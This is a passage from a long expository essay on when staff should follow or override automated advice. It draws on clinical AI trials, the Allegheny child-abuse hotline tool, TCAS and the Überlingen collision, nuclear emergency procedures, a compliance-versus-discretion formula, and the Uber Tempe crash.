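The physicians missed more correct answers by not following CORA when it was right than by following it when it was wrong. They gave up a correct answer 17 times when CORA was wrong. They ended up with a wrong answer 67 times when CORA was right, and in 61 of those cases they had started with a wrong answer and did not switch to CORA's correct one. CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, so a physician who copied it every time would have beaten the average of those who used their own judgment, but would have caught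 none of its errors.

Physicians were more likely to switch to CORA's answer when they thought at least one of its sources supported it, whether the answer was right or wrong. They adopted a correct answer from CORA in 76.9% of cases when they saw support for it, compared with 34.0% when they saw none. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 cases when they saw support for CORA's answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw none. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately.

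People make some of the same mistakes as a machine without being prompted by it, so agreement with a wrong machine is not always automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often people make the same mistakes unprompted. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A diagnostic assistant listened to all of them, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some. The three researchers' listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

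When the assistant was wrong and the doctors could see its suggestion, their leading diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When they couldn't see it, they still made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40%), so seeing the suggestion probably didn't cause all 29 errors. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant and could be due to chance.

When the assistant was not wrong, doctors agreed with it in 82% of consultations if they saw its suggestion and 64% if they didn't. Seeing the suggestions therefore seems to have increased doctors' agreement with wrong ones about as much as with right ones. Doctors still benefited overall, because the assistant was right more often than wrong. After adjustment, their final three diagnoses included the correct one in about 75% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62% without.

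People also refuse good advice outside the laboratory. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where clinicians ignored many recommendations that would have helped their patients. In a parallel study, they said that poor responses had made them lose confidence in the tool.

### Rare errors and silent ones

In trials with planted errors, reviewers see wrong advice more often than they would in normal use. A crossover trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) came closer to normal use of an accurate tool, since the displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists became less accurate with AI in 32 observations, and 12 of those met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Those 12 are 0.2% of all observations,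 which is the better guide to how much damage the tool does. For judging the pathologists as a safeguard, the better figure is 10%, the share of the model's 120 wrong predictions that led to such harm.

Advice from a weaker tool can do more harm than good when it changes someone's mind. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, and the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold. In 560 assessments with AI, the experts switched to the software's side of the threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and gave up a correct answer in 38.

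Software also makes errors by failing to flag problems, and a reviewer who checks only what it flags will miss these. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and contained an unusually high share of errors. But if the result holds for other kinds of alert, a hospital can't assume that nurses will find the patients its software misses as readily as they would without it.

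Even so, AI-assisted screening can find more cancers than ordinary screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and the reading workload fell by 44%. The trial is strong evidence for AI-assisted screening as a whole, but it doesn't show how often the radiologists caught the AI's errors.

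### People, machines and the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together.

People with AI did better than people alone, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. Both results can be true of the same hospital. A manager deciding whether to give doctors the software would look at the gain of 0.64, while one who wants to know whether a doctor's review improves on the software's output would care more about the loss.

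The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment on sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the machine is wrong.

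Combinations of people and AI tended to lose on decisions and did better when people were creating something, such as a text or an image, although few experiments covered creative work. Explanations from the AI and displays of its confidence made no clear difference.

Human checks may still be useful despite these averages, because the experiments scored accuracy, which counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary second scan equally unless the researchers weighted them. A reviewer who catches a few deadly errors but adds many trivial ones may be worth having even if the combined score falls. The meta-analysis also covers a period that ended before most trials of doctors using language models.

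Later trials have mostly strengthened the finding that AI helps people, but they haven't overturned the finding that people with AI generally don't outperform the better of the two working alone. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians scored 76% on difficult cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews this literature, describes two more recent randomised trials with better results for the doctors. Goh and colleagues (2025) found that physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care, though they took longer. Everett and colleagues (2026) found that AI improved diagnosis whether physicians consulted it before or after forming their own view. The physicians with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in either trial. Cusacovich and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, and in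 Chanda and colleagues' study the physicians with CORA did worse than CORA alone.

### The Allegheny child-abuse hotline

Studies that use written cases leave out workplace conditions, and some of the best evidence from a real workplace comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Since August 2016, staff on the county's child-abuse hotline have used software called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports to investigate. It searches county records on the family and produces a risk score from 1 to 20. The score mainly reflects the estimated chance that the county will remove the child from home within two years, and does not measure whether the allegation is true.

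For most reports, the call screener weighs the score against what the caller said and what the records show, then recommends whether to investigate. The highest scores trigger a mandatory investigation, which a supervisor can override but the screener can't.

For a time, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores, and staff didn't know. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They recalculated the scores correctly and compared them with the staff's decisions. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. This held even for mandatory investigations, where staff needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the score.

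The finding is encouraging because the families were real and nobody had planted the errors for staff to find. Staff had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history themselves, so a score that was badly off could seem odd to them. But the errors were only cases where the software displayed a different number from the one its model should have produced. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a family, and the study doesn't show that staff would notice.

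Staff decisions affected racial disparities as well as accuracy. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) estimated that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20% if the county had followed the algorithm alone. With staff making the decisions, it was 9%.

Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed hotline staff and watched them work. Staff used knowledge of families that the software lacked, but described organisational pressure over how they used the score. They also saw a mismatch between their job, which was to judge whether a child was safe now, and the score, which forecast what might happen over two years. A screener who disagrees with a high score may therefore have found an error, or may be answering a different question.

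The miscalculated scores in the natural experiment came from the original version of the tool. In late 2018 the county replaced it with a rebuilt model and revised rules, but kept the mandatory investigations and the supervisor's power to override them. Kawakami and colleagues studied staff who were using the newer version. Neither study can show how the hotline works in 2026.

### Loss of skill

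Even a reviewer who starts out better than the machine may not stay better. Doctors who rely on software to find things may become worse at finding them unaided, which would also make them less able to notice what the software has missed.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. In one randomised trial, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied what happened to doctors' performance when the AI was off.

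A study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that introduced AI into routine practice counted only colonoscopies performed without it. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

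The 95% confidence interval for the fall in detection runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the link with AI remained after statistical adjustment. But the study was a before-and-after comparison, with no similar centres that went without AI. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the records didn't capture, or detection may have fallen for some other reason over those months. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline lasts. If the decline is real, doctors may have lost skill, or they may have been less attentive when they knew the AI was off.

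Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 for peer-reviewed work on this question and found no other direct study, and so no published replication of the result. The result does not prove that AI makes doctors worse, but it would also be a mistake to assume that their skills will be there when the software fails. A hospital could find out by regularly measuring how its own staff perform without AI.

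### What helps a reviewer catch errors

Information from outside the system seems to matter most for catching errors. The Allegheny staff had the caller's story, and Adam Hart saw a dialysis catheter. In Chanda and colleagues' study, almost every physician who already had the right answer and saw no support for CORA's wrong one kept it. An explanation from the same system is a poor substitute, because it can be wrong in the same way. According to *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations didn't remove the harm. A second, independent source can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians, scores were 7.6 percentage points higher when physicians saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light warning derived from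 three other models.

A reviewer must also be able to check the advice with reasonable effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, links automation bias to how hard it is to verify an output. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot in seconds, but checking a diagnosis of a complicated illness can take as much work as making it.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from the machine's errors. Very experienced radiologists in the mammography study resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. In the Madrid simulation, the doctors who were weakest without AI gained about 35 percentage points from it, while the strongest showed no clear gain. On the easiest cases, doctors did nearly 8 points worse with AI than without. These subgroup results are exploratory, but they suggest that hospitals shouldn't expect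 the same tool to help every doctor or every patient.

The evidence on whether more time helps reviewers catch errors is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave up correct judgments at a rate of about 7% with or without time pressure, but the pressure appeared to make their errors larger. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had more than twelve minutes per case and still followed bad advice. More time doesn't help a reviewer who isn't looking for an error or can't recognise one, though too little time can make review impossible, as it did at Cigna.

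Feedback probably helps, although these trials didn't test it. A nurse who sees alerts one at a time can't tell how many are false unless someone counts them and tells her. Otherwise, she has to go by the cases she remembers, and a few bad ones may put her off good advice, as they did in Kenya.

Much of this research leaves out the pressures that staff face at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, observe that oversight experiments mostly use artificial checking tasks and that few researchers have studied how people oversee AI in real workplaces. Few experiments include a penalty for overriding the machine. Qazi and colleagues let physicians ignore ChatGPT, Chanda and colleagues let them keep their own answers, and Cusacovich and colleagues let them override anything on the screen. Their participants did not have to phone a supervisor,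 explain a disagreement in writing or worry about a monthly target, and none could lose a job or face a lawsuit. Mock-jury studies have begun to examine the fear of being sued.

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, reviewers in the experiments had the power to change the outcome, and nothing in the experiments weakened their motive to use it. The physicians still let many errors through. Staff who face extra work or penalties for each override would probably let through more, but how many more is unknown. Researchers could find out by asking half of the participants in such a trial to justify every override in writing, then counting separately the wrong outputs each group accepts and the right ones it rejects.

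## When is it right to require staff to follow the machine?

Reviewers who are allowed to reject a machine's advice miss some of its errors and also reject some advice that was right. An employer could conclude that staff should simply obey. Aviation regulators reached that conclusion, with good reason, about the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which instructs pilots of large airliners to climb or descend when another aircraft gets dangerously close. TCAS runs on fixed rules and doesn't learn from data, but pilots, like the nurse with the sepsis alert, have to decide whether to do what a machine recommends.

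### How two aircraft avoid each other

TCAS works without any equipment on the ground. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. Every second, it recalculates how soon each aircraft will be closest. At cruising height, pilots get a "traffic advisory" to look for the other aircraft about 48 seconds before that moment, and a "resolution advisory", such as "climb, climb", about 35 seconds before it. Pilots should react to the resolution advisory within five seconds and reach a climb or descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute.

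If two aircraft with TCAS are in danger of colliding, their units coordinate to order one crew to climb and the other to descend. Starting from level flight, a crew that responds as expected moves about 700 feet up or down in 35 seconds. If both crews comply, their vertical separation increases by about 1,400 feet. If one complies and the other stays level, it increases by about 700 feet. But if one complies and the other does the opposite of its advisory, both aircraft move about 700 feet in the same direction and their vertical separation doesn't change.

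A crew that does the opposite of its advisory removes the protection for both aircraft, even when the other crew follows its own advisory. If each crew independently did this one time in ten, the aircraft would move in the same direction in 18% of encounters (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If both crews did it, the aircraft would still separate, but neither crew could know in advance that the other would do the same.

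### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 with two pilots was flying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, on paths that crossed at a right angle. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. German accident investigators reconstructed the events in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

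The controller was working alone at two workstations. His colleague had gone to rest, which management had tolerated on quiet nights for years. Technicians were working on the system, so the radar no longer displayed its visual collision warning, and the controller didn't know this. The work also meant that the direct phone lines to neighbouring centres were off for most of the 15 minutes before the collision. He was also busy with a delayed Airbus. Controllers in Karlsruhe got a warning about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone him eleven times. They didn't try to warn the aircraft on the emergency frequency because their rules required them to coordinate with Zurich before intervening.

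| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both crews get a traffic advisory. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. |
| 21:34:56 | As the Tupolev starts down, its crew gets the advisory "climb". The Boeing's crew gets "descend" and complies. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it. |
| 21:35:10 | The Boeing's crew gets "increase descent". |
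| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent by radio. The controller doesn't hear it. |
| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's crew gets "increase climb" but keeps descending. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. All 71 people die. |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the conflict. A copilot sitting behind the others, with no official role on that flight, pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was "guiding us down". Six seconds after the advisory, the pilot flying pulled back on the controls, and the descent stopped getting steeper. Then the controller repeated his instruction, and the pilot pushed forward again. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left.

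The Boeing's crew followed its TCAS advisories, but the faster descent brought it closer to the Tupolev's altitude. TCAS can reverse its advice if a crew goes the wrong way, but only if the aircraft that would now climb is already more than 100 feet above the other. These two were descending at almost the same rate with less than 100 feet between them, so TCAS did not reverse its advice.

The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the danger too late, and the Tupolev's crew flew against its TCAS advisory. But it also found that the controller's late instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not issued any advisories. TCAS would probably have prevented it too if both crews had followed it. Judging by the recorded rates of descent, the Boeing would have passed several hundred feet below the Tupolev even if the Tupolev had only stayed level.

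The case for compulsory compliance therefore holds even if TCAS's advice is no better than the controller's. Both crews have to follow the same source, and TCAS can give them coordinated orders at the same moment, whereas a controller may be looking at another screen. The pilots also know too little to improve on the advice. In the investigators' words, the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". At night, with the aircraft closing at over 700 knots, neither crew could have avoided the other by sight, and the Tupolev's navigator thought the Boeing would pass beneath them.

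### The rule and its exceptions

In 2002, the rules left open whether pilots had to follow a TCAS advisory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, said that nothing in its TCAS procedures should stop pilots from using their "best judgement and full authority". The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, but it also ranked the correct execution of controllers' instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision, and that night the crew couldn't do both. The BFU counted these contradictions among the systemic causes, along with the staffing in Zurich. Unlike the Tupolev's crew, the Boeing's pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator.

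Three months after the accident, the investigators asked ICAO to require pilots to follow advisories whatever the controller said. The international rules now require this. *Resolution advisories* (2025), a page from the Swiss aviation regulator BAZL, describes an airliner on approach whose crew was ordered to climb because a small aircraft was doing aerobatics beneath it. The crew has to obey such an order at once, even if it contradicts air traffic control.

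The written rules exempt pilots from following an advisory if doing so would endanger their own aircraft, for instance by stalling it, and a warning that the aircraft is about to hit the ground takes priority. They still must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. American guidance from 2001 also excused a crew that had definitely seen the other aircraft and could keep clear of it, but added that such a crew "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe operation". Pilots judge for themselves whether an exception applies and, unlike the nurse who has to find a supervisor, don't need permission first.

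Under the rules, once a crew leaves its assigned path to follow an advisory, the controller is also no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others affected by the manoeuvre. When a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's course. The controller becomes responsible again after acknowledging that the aircraft is back on its assigned path, or is returning to it and has accepted a new instruction.

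This release already existed in 2002, but it didn't help at Überlingen because the ban on interfering takes effect only when the controller hears the crew's report. The Boeing's copilot had been in the lavatory and the radio frequency was busy, so 23 seconds passed before the crew could report. Another aircraft's call then drowned out part of the message. The investigators recommended that aircraft transmit advisories to controllers automatically.

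### How often pilots comply

Pilots often don't follow the advisories, even when the rule is clear and their own lives are at stake. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, analysed radar data from more than nine million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe. They assessed compliance with the first advisory in 1,176 cases where it lasted at least eight seconds.

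Drozdowski and Michalski's article on the study, *What's going on up there?*, reported that crews followed 38% of advisories and either ignored or flew opposite to 58%, with the remaining few in between. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal by the international federations of pilots and controllers, says 34% of responses were in the opposite direction. FlightGlobal puts the figure at up to 22% for "climb" and "descend" advisories alone.

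The eight-second check behind the 38% is stricter than it looks. A pilot in level flight who takes the permitted five seconds to react and then accelerates at the expected rate would reach the required descent after 8.1 seconds, and so narrowly fail. At twelve seconds the results were much better, but crews were still flying almost a third of the advisories incorrectly. Some pilots responded late or too gently, which is less dangerous than going the wrong way.

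This may also be why pilots report fewer failures than the radar shows, since a pilot who climbed too slowly may well remember having complied. In the *TCAS RA Survey*, which covered the five years to 2017, about 15% of pilots who had received an advisory said they had been involved in a case where the crew didn't follow one.

Michalski and Drozdowski found that following advisories increased the vertical distance between aircraft. They didn't investigate why crews failed to comply, so their data can't show whether the pilots were confused, surprised or confident that they could see the other aircraft. Failure to follow advisories remains among Europe's top five operational safety hazards, according to SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025).

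Their data also limit the argument from coordination. In 84% of the encounters, only one of the two aircraft got an advisory, so there was no opposite advisory to the other aircraft that disobeying could undermine. But pilots can't tell from the cockpit which kind of encounter they are in, so it makes sense to have one rule for both.

A stricter rule would probably achieve little, since the present one is already strict. IATA's *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material*, written for airlines by their trade association, recommends training pilots and making sure they understand the risks of a wrong response. Manufacturers can also make it easier to comply. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes two functions, one that lets the autopilot fly the manoeuvre and one that prevents some unnecessary alerts.

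### How ACAS X chooses its advice

The successor to TCAS, a family of systems called ACAS X, arrives at its advice differently. TCAS projects the aircraft's paths forward and applies rules that engineers wrote by hand. For ACAS X, engineers did most of the calculation in advance:

1. They built a statistical model of how two aircraft might move from one second to the next, which allows for pilots who respond late or not at all.
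2. They gave each undesirable event a cost. A near-collision has a very high cost, while an alert or a change of advice has a small one.
3. A computer worked backwards from the moment of closest approach. For each combination of height difference, vertical speeds and time remaining, it calculated the average future cost of every possible advisory, including none, and stored the results in a table.
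4. In flight, the system estimates the positions of both aircraft, allows for errors in its sensors, looks up the costs and issues the advisory with the lowest one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision does 1 unit of harm and an alert does 0.001. If the chance of a collision is 1 in 200 without an alert and 1 in 10,000 with one, the expected harm is 0.005 without the alert and 0.0011 with it, so the system alerts. If the chance without an alert is only 1 in 2,000, the expected harm is 0.0005, less than that of the alert itself, so the system does not alert. Pilots have to obey every alert, but fewer needless ones should give them more reason to trust the rest.

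### Nuclear control rooms

Operators in a nuclear power station also have to follow procedures in an emergency, but engineers write those procedures in advance and can cover only the faults they have thought of. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators had learned not to let a vessel called the pressuriser fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water when its gauge read high. But a valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing coolant, and part of the core melted.

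Yves Dien, a researcher at the French electricity company EDF, studied how operators should use emergency procedures. Dien, Llory and Montmayeul (1992), in *Operator's knowledge, skill and know-how during the use of emergency procedures*, argued that safety in an accident depends on "the intelligent implementation of operating procedures". They considered what this implies for writing procedures and training operators, and asked whether cultural obstacles limit how much either can improve. Dien (1998) returned to how operators have to use procedures in *Safety and application of procedures*.

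Intelligent implementation requires the operator to carry out the steps while checking that the plant's behavior matches the procedure's assumptions. These tasks can conflict, because an operator absorbed in one step is less likely to notice that the whole procedure is for a different accident.

French plants divided the work between operators and an engineer. According to a 1998 account in Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference, the operators had thirty minutes before they needed to start manual actions. That is about fifty times as long as a pilot has after a TCAS advisory. The engineer confirmed the operators' diagnosis and watched the main measurements for any sign that the strategy had to change. This role was close to that of the independent overseer Baum and Laux recommend, but the engineer sat in the control room with the operators and could step in during the accident.

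Regulators distinguish a nuclear plant's procedures from its operating limits, the boundaries within which it has to run. *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants*, a guide from the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, makes recommendations on both. In an emergency, American regulations (10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y)) let a plant depart from its licence conditions, including the operating limits, if the public needs protection immediately and no permitted action would obviously protect it as well. A licensed senior operator has to approve the departure first. Staff need permission, as they do on the nurse's ward, but here the person who gives it knows the plant and is close at hand.

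### A test for discretion

A simple calculation can help to decide between compulsory compliance and discretion, meaning that staff may reject the advice. It uses five quantities:

- m is the share of the machine's advice that is wrong.
- d is the share of wrong advice that staff reject.
- a is the share of right advice that staff reject.
- H is the harm done by following wrong advice.
- K is the harm done by rejecting right advice.

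If staff always comply, they follow all the wrong advice, and the average harm for each piece of advice is m × H. If they have discretion, they still follow some of the wrong advice, which causes harm of m × (1 − d) × H, and they reject some of the right advice, which adds (1 − m) × a × K. Discretion is better when its total is lower, which simplifies to:

**m × d × H > (1 − m) × a × K**

The left side is the harm staff prevent by catching errors, and the right side is the harm they cause by overruling good advice.

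Suppose staff reject 60% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice (d = 0.6 and a = 0.1). These are illustrative values, and they flatter the reviewers: the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' trial ended up avoiding only about a third of the software's errors. For 1,000 pieces of advice, two machines give these results:

| | Wrong 5% of the time | Wrong 88% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice that staff reject | 30 | 528 |
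| Right advice that staff reject | 95 | 12 |
| Discretion is better if | K is less than about 0.32 × H | K is less than 44 × H |

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, it is better to require staff to follow the first machine. Staff using their own judgment would catch most of its errors, but it makes so few that they would correct it in only 3% of cases and wrongly override it in 9.5%. With the same staff and equal harms, discretion becomes worthwhile once the machine is wrong more than one time in seven.

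The second machine resembles the original Epic sepsis model at Michigan, whose alerts were right 12% of the time. Letting staff use their judgment is better unless failing to act on a correct alert is more than 44 times as harmful as acting on a false one.

It depends on what the protocol requires staff to do. If an alert only requires a nurse to examine the patient, a false alarm takes a few minutes, and a missed case of sepsis could easily be 44 times worse, so a hospital can reasonably require the examination. If the alert requires two litres of fluid, the harm of a missed case relative to that of a false alarm is much lower, because giving the fluid unnecessarily could seriously harm a patient like Adam Hart's.

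A hospital could also ignore the alerts altogether. With these numbers, ignoring them would do less harm than letting staff use their judgment if K were less than about 3.3 times H. An alert that is usually wrong is therefore worth having only if missed cases are considerably worse than false alarms.

The case for requiring compliance is clear for TCAS. Pilots have little chance of recognising a wrong advisory in 35 seconds, so d is low. Following an unnecessary advisory usually means a brief climb or descent, while rejecting a correct one may kill everyone on both aircraft. The written exception covers the cases where these values change. When the ground warning sounds, following the advisory could be fatal, and the crew has separate evidence that the advisory is wrong. In a nuclear accident, m may be high because nobody foresaw the fault, and d is higher because the operators have more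 time and a second person to check.

The reasons for requiring pilots to follow a machine don't apply to an insurer's forecast of when a patient should leave a nursing home. The care coordinator has days to decide and has information about the patient that the software lacks, and letting one patient stay an extra week doesn't endanger another.

### What the test leaves out

The calculation treats each decision separately, so it leaves out the main argument for TCAS, which is that a crew's choice also affects the other aircraft. K has to include that effect.

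The test also uses average harms. Staff may be best at spotting the errors that would do the most damage, because a treatment that is dangerous for a particular patient tends to look odd. The errors they catch would then be worse than average, and the test would undervalue discretion. It could also overvalue discretion, if the worst errors are the ones nobody notices.

The machine's error rate also changes over time. An employer that forbids overrides may take longer to notice a rise, because staff rejecting the machine's advice is one of the first signs that something is wrong.

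The quantities d and a also depend on the employer. A compulsory rule may lower d over the years, because staff who never act on their doubts get out of the habit of checking. An employer that then measures d will find that its staff catch few errors, and may wrongly take this as proof that they should have no discretion.

The test assumes that staff obey a compulsory rule, but the radar data show that many pilots don't. It leaves out the time that reviewing takes, and it allows only two choices, although a nurse can often order another medical test or ask a colleague. It also doesn't cover fairness or consent. A patient may be entitled to have a person consider her case even if the software would make fewer mistakes on average.

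## Who is held responsible when the outcome is bad?

The TCAS rules partly settle responsibility in advance. A controller is not responsible for separating an aircraft whose crew is following an advisory. Most workplaces that use AI have no such rule, so people argue about responsibility after someone has been hurt.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame for a bad outcome tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had only limited control over the machine. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. An operator can absorb blame in a similar way, but this protects the technology rather than the operator. It leaves an accountability gap, in which someone who had little control over a decision answers for it in place of those who did.

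One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot stopped working, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall they could have recovered from. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Some mentioned further down that Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but hadn't yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

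Elish also describes how certification can produce this result. Under the standards she cites, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot has still met its standard, which leaves the pilot as the only part of the system that could have failed.

Operators aren't blamed after every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. Patients and families sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, widely reported accidents. Her article analyses public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, although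 she thinks perceptions can influence the law.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

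| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down. |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object and assumes she is stationary. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object. |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will continue along the next lane. |
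| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible. A one-second delay on braking begins, with no alert to Vasquez. |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up. |
| 0.2 | The delay ends. The car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer. |
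| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph. |

The software detected Herzberg early but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators for this.

Uber added the one-second delay because it worried false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software could check whether the danger was real, or the operator could take over. If the strongest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the car didn't brake hard to reduce the impact.

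The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Uber and Volvo said the two sets of radar might interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. With its emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But in an independent British test with a dummy and a bicycle, a standard car of the same model also either stopped in time or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and ran both systems together.

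Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person. Uber said that a new tablet had made recording simpler and that the change let it put more cars on the road. The NTSB found that the change also gave the remaining operator more to do and removed someone who might have noticed the danger or reminded her to watch the road.

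Vasquez's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed that she hadn't. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), her lawyers later said she was looking at a work messaging program on her company phone, and that the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat.

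The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its failure to address automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The investigators wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

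Uber could have learned that operators were using their phones, because it had cameras pointed at them. In the eleven months to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, of whom it retrained nine and fired nine. But managers rarely reviewed the videos, usually after someone had reported a problem, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. She had driven the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode and had received an award for her performance in late 2017.

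### The legal outcomes in Tempe

Uber settled with Herzberg's family eleven days after the crash, on undisclosed terms (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*). Arizona's governor also stopped the company from testing self-driving cars in the state.

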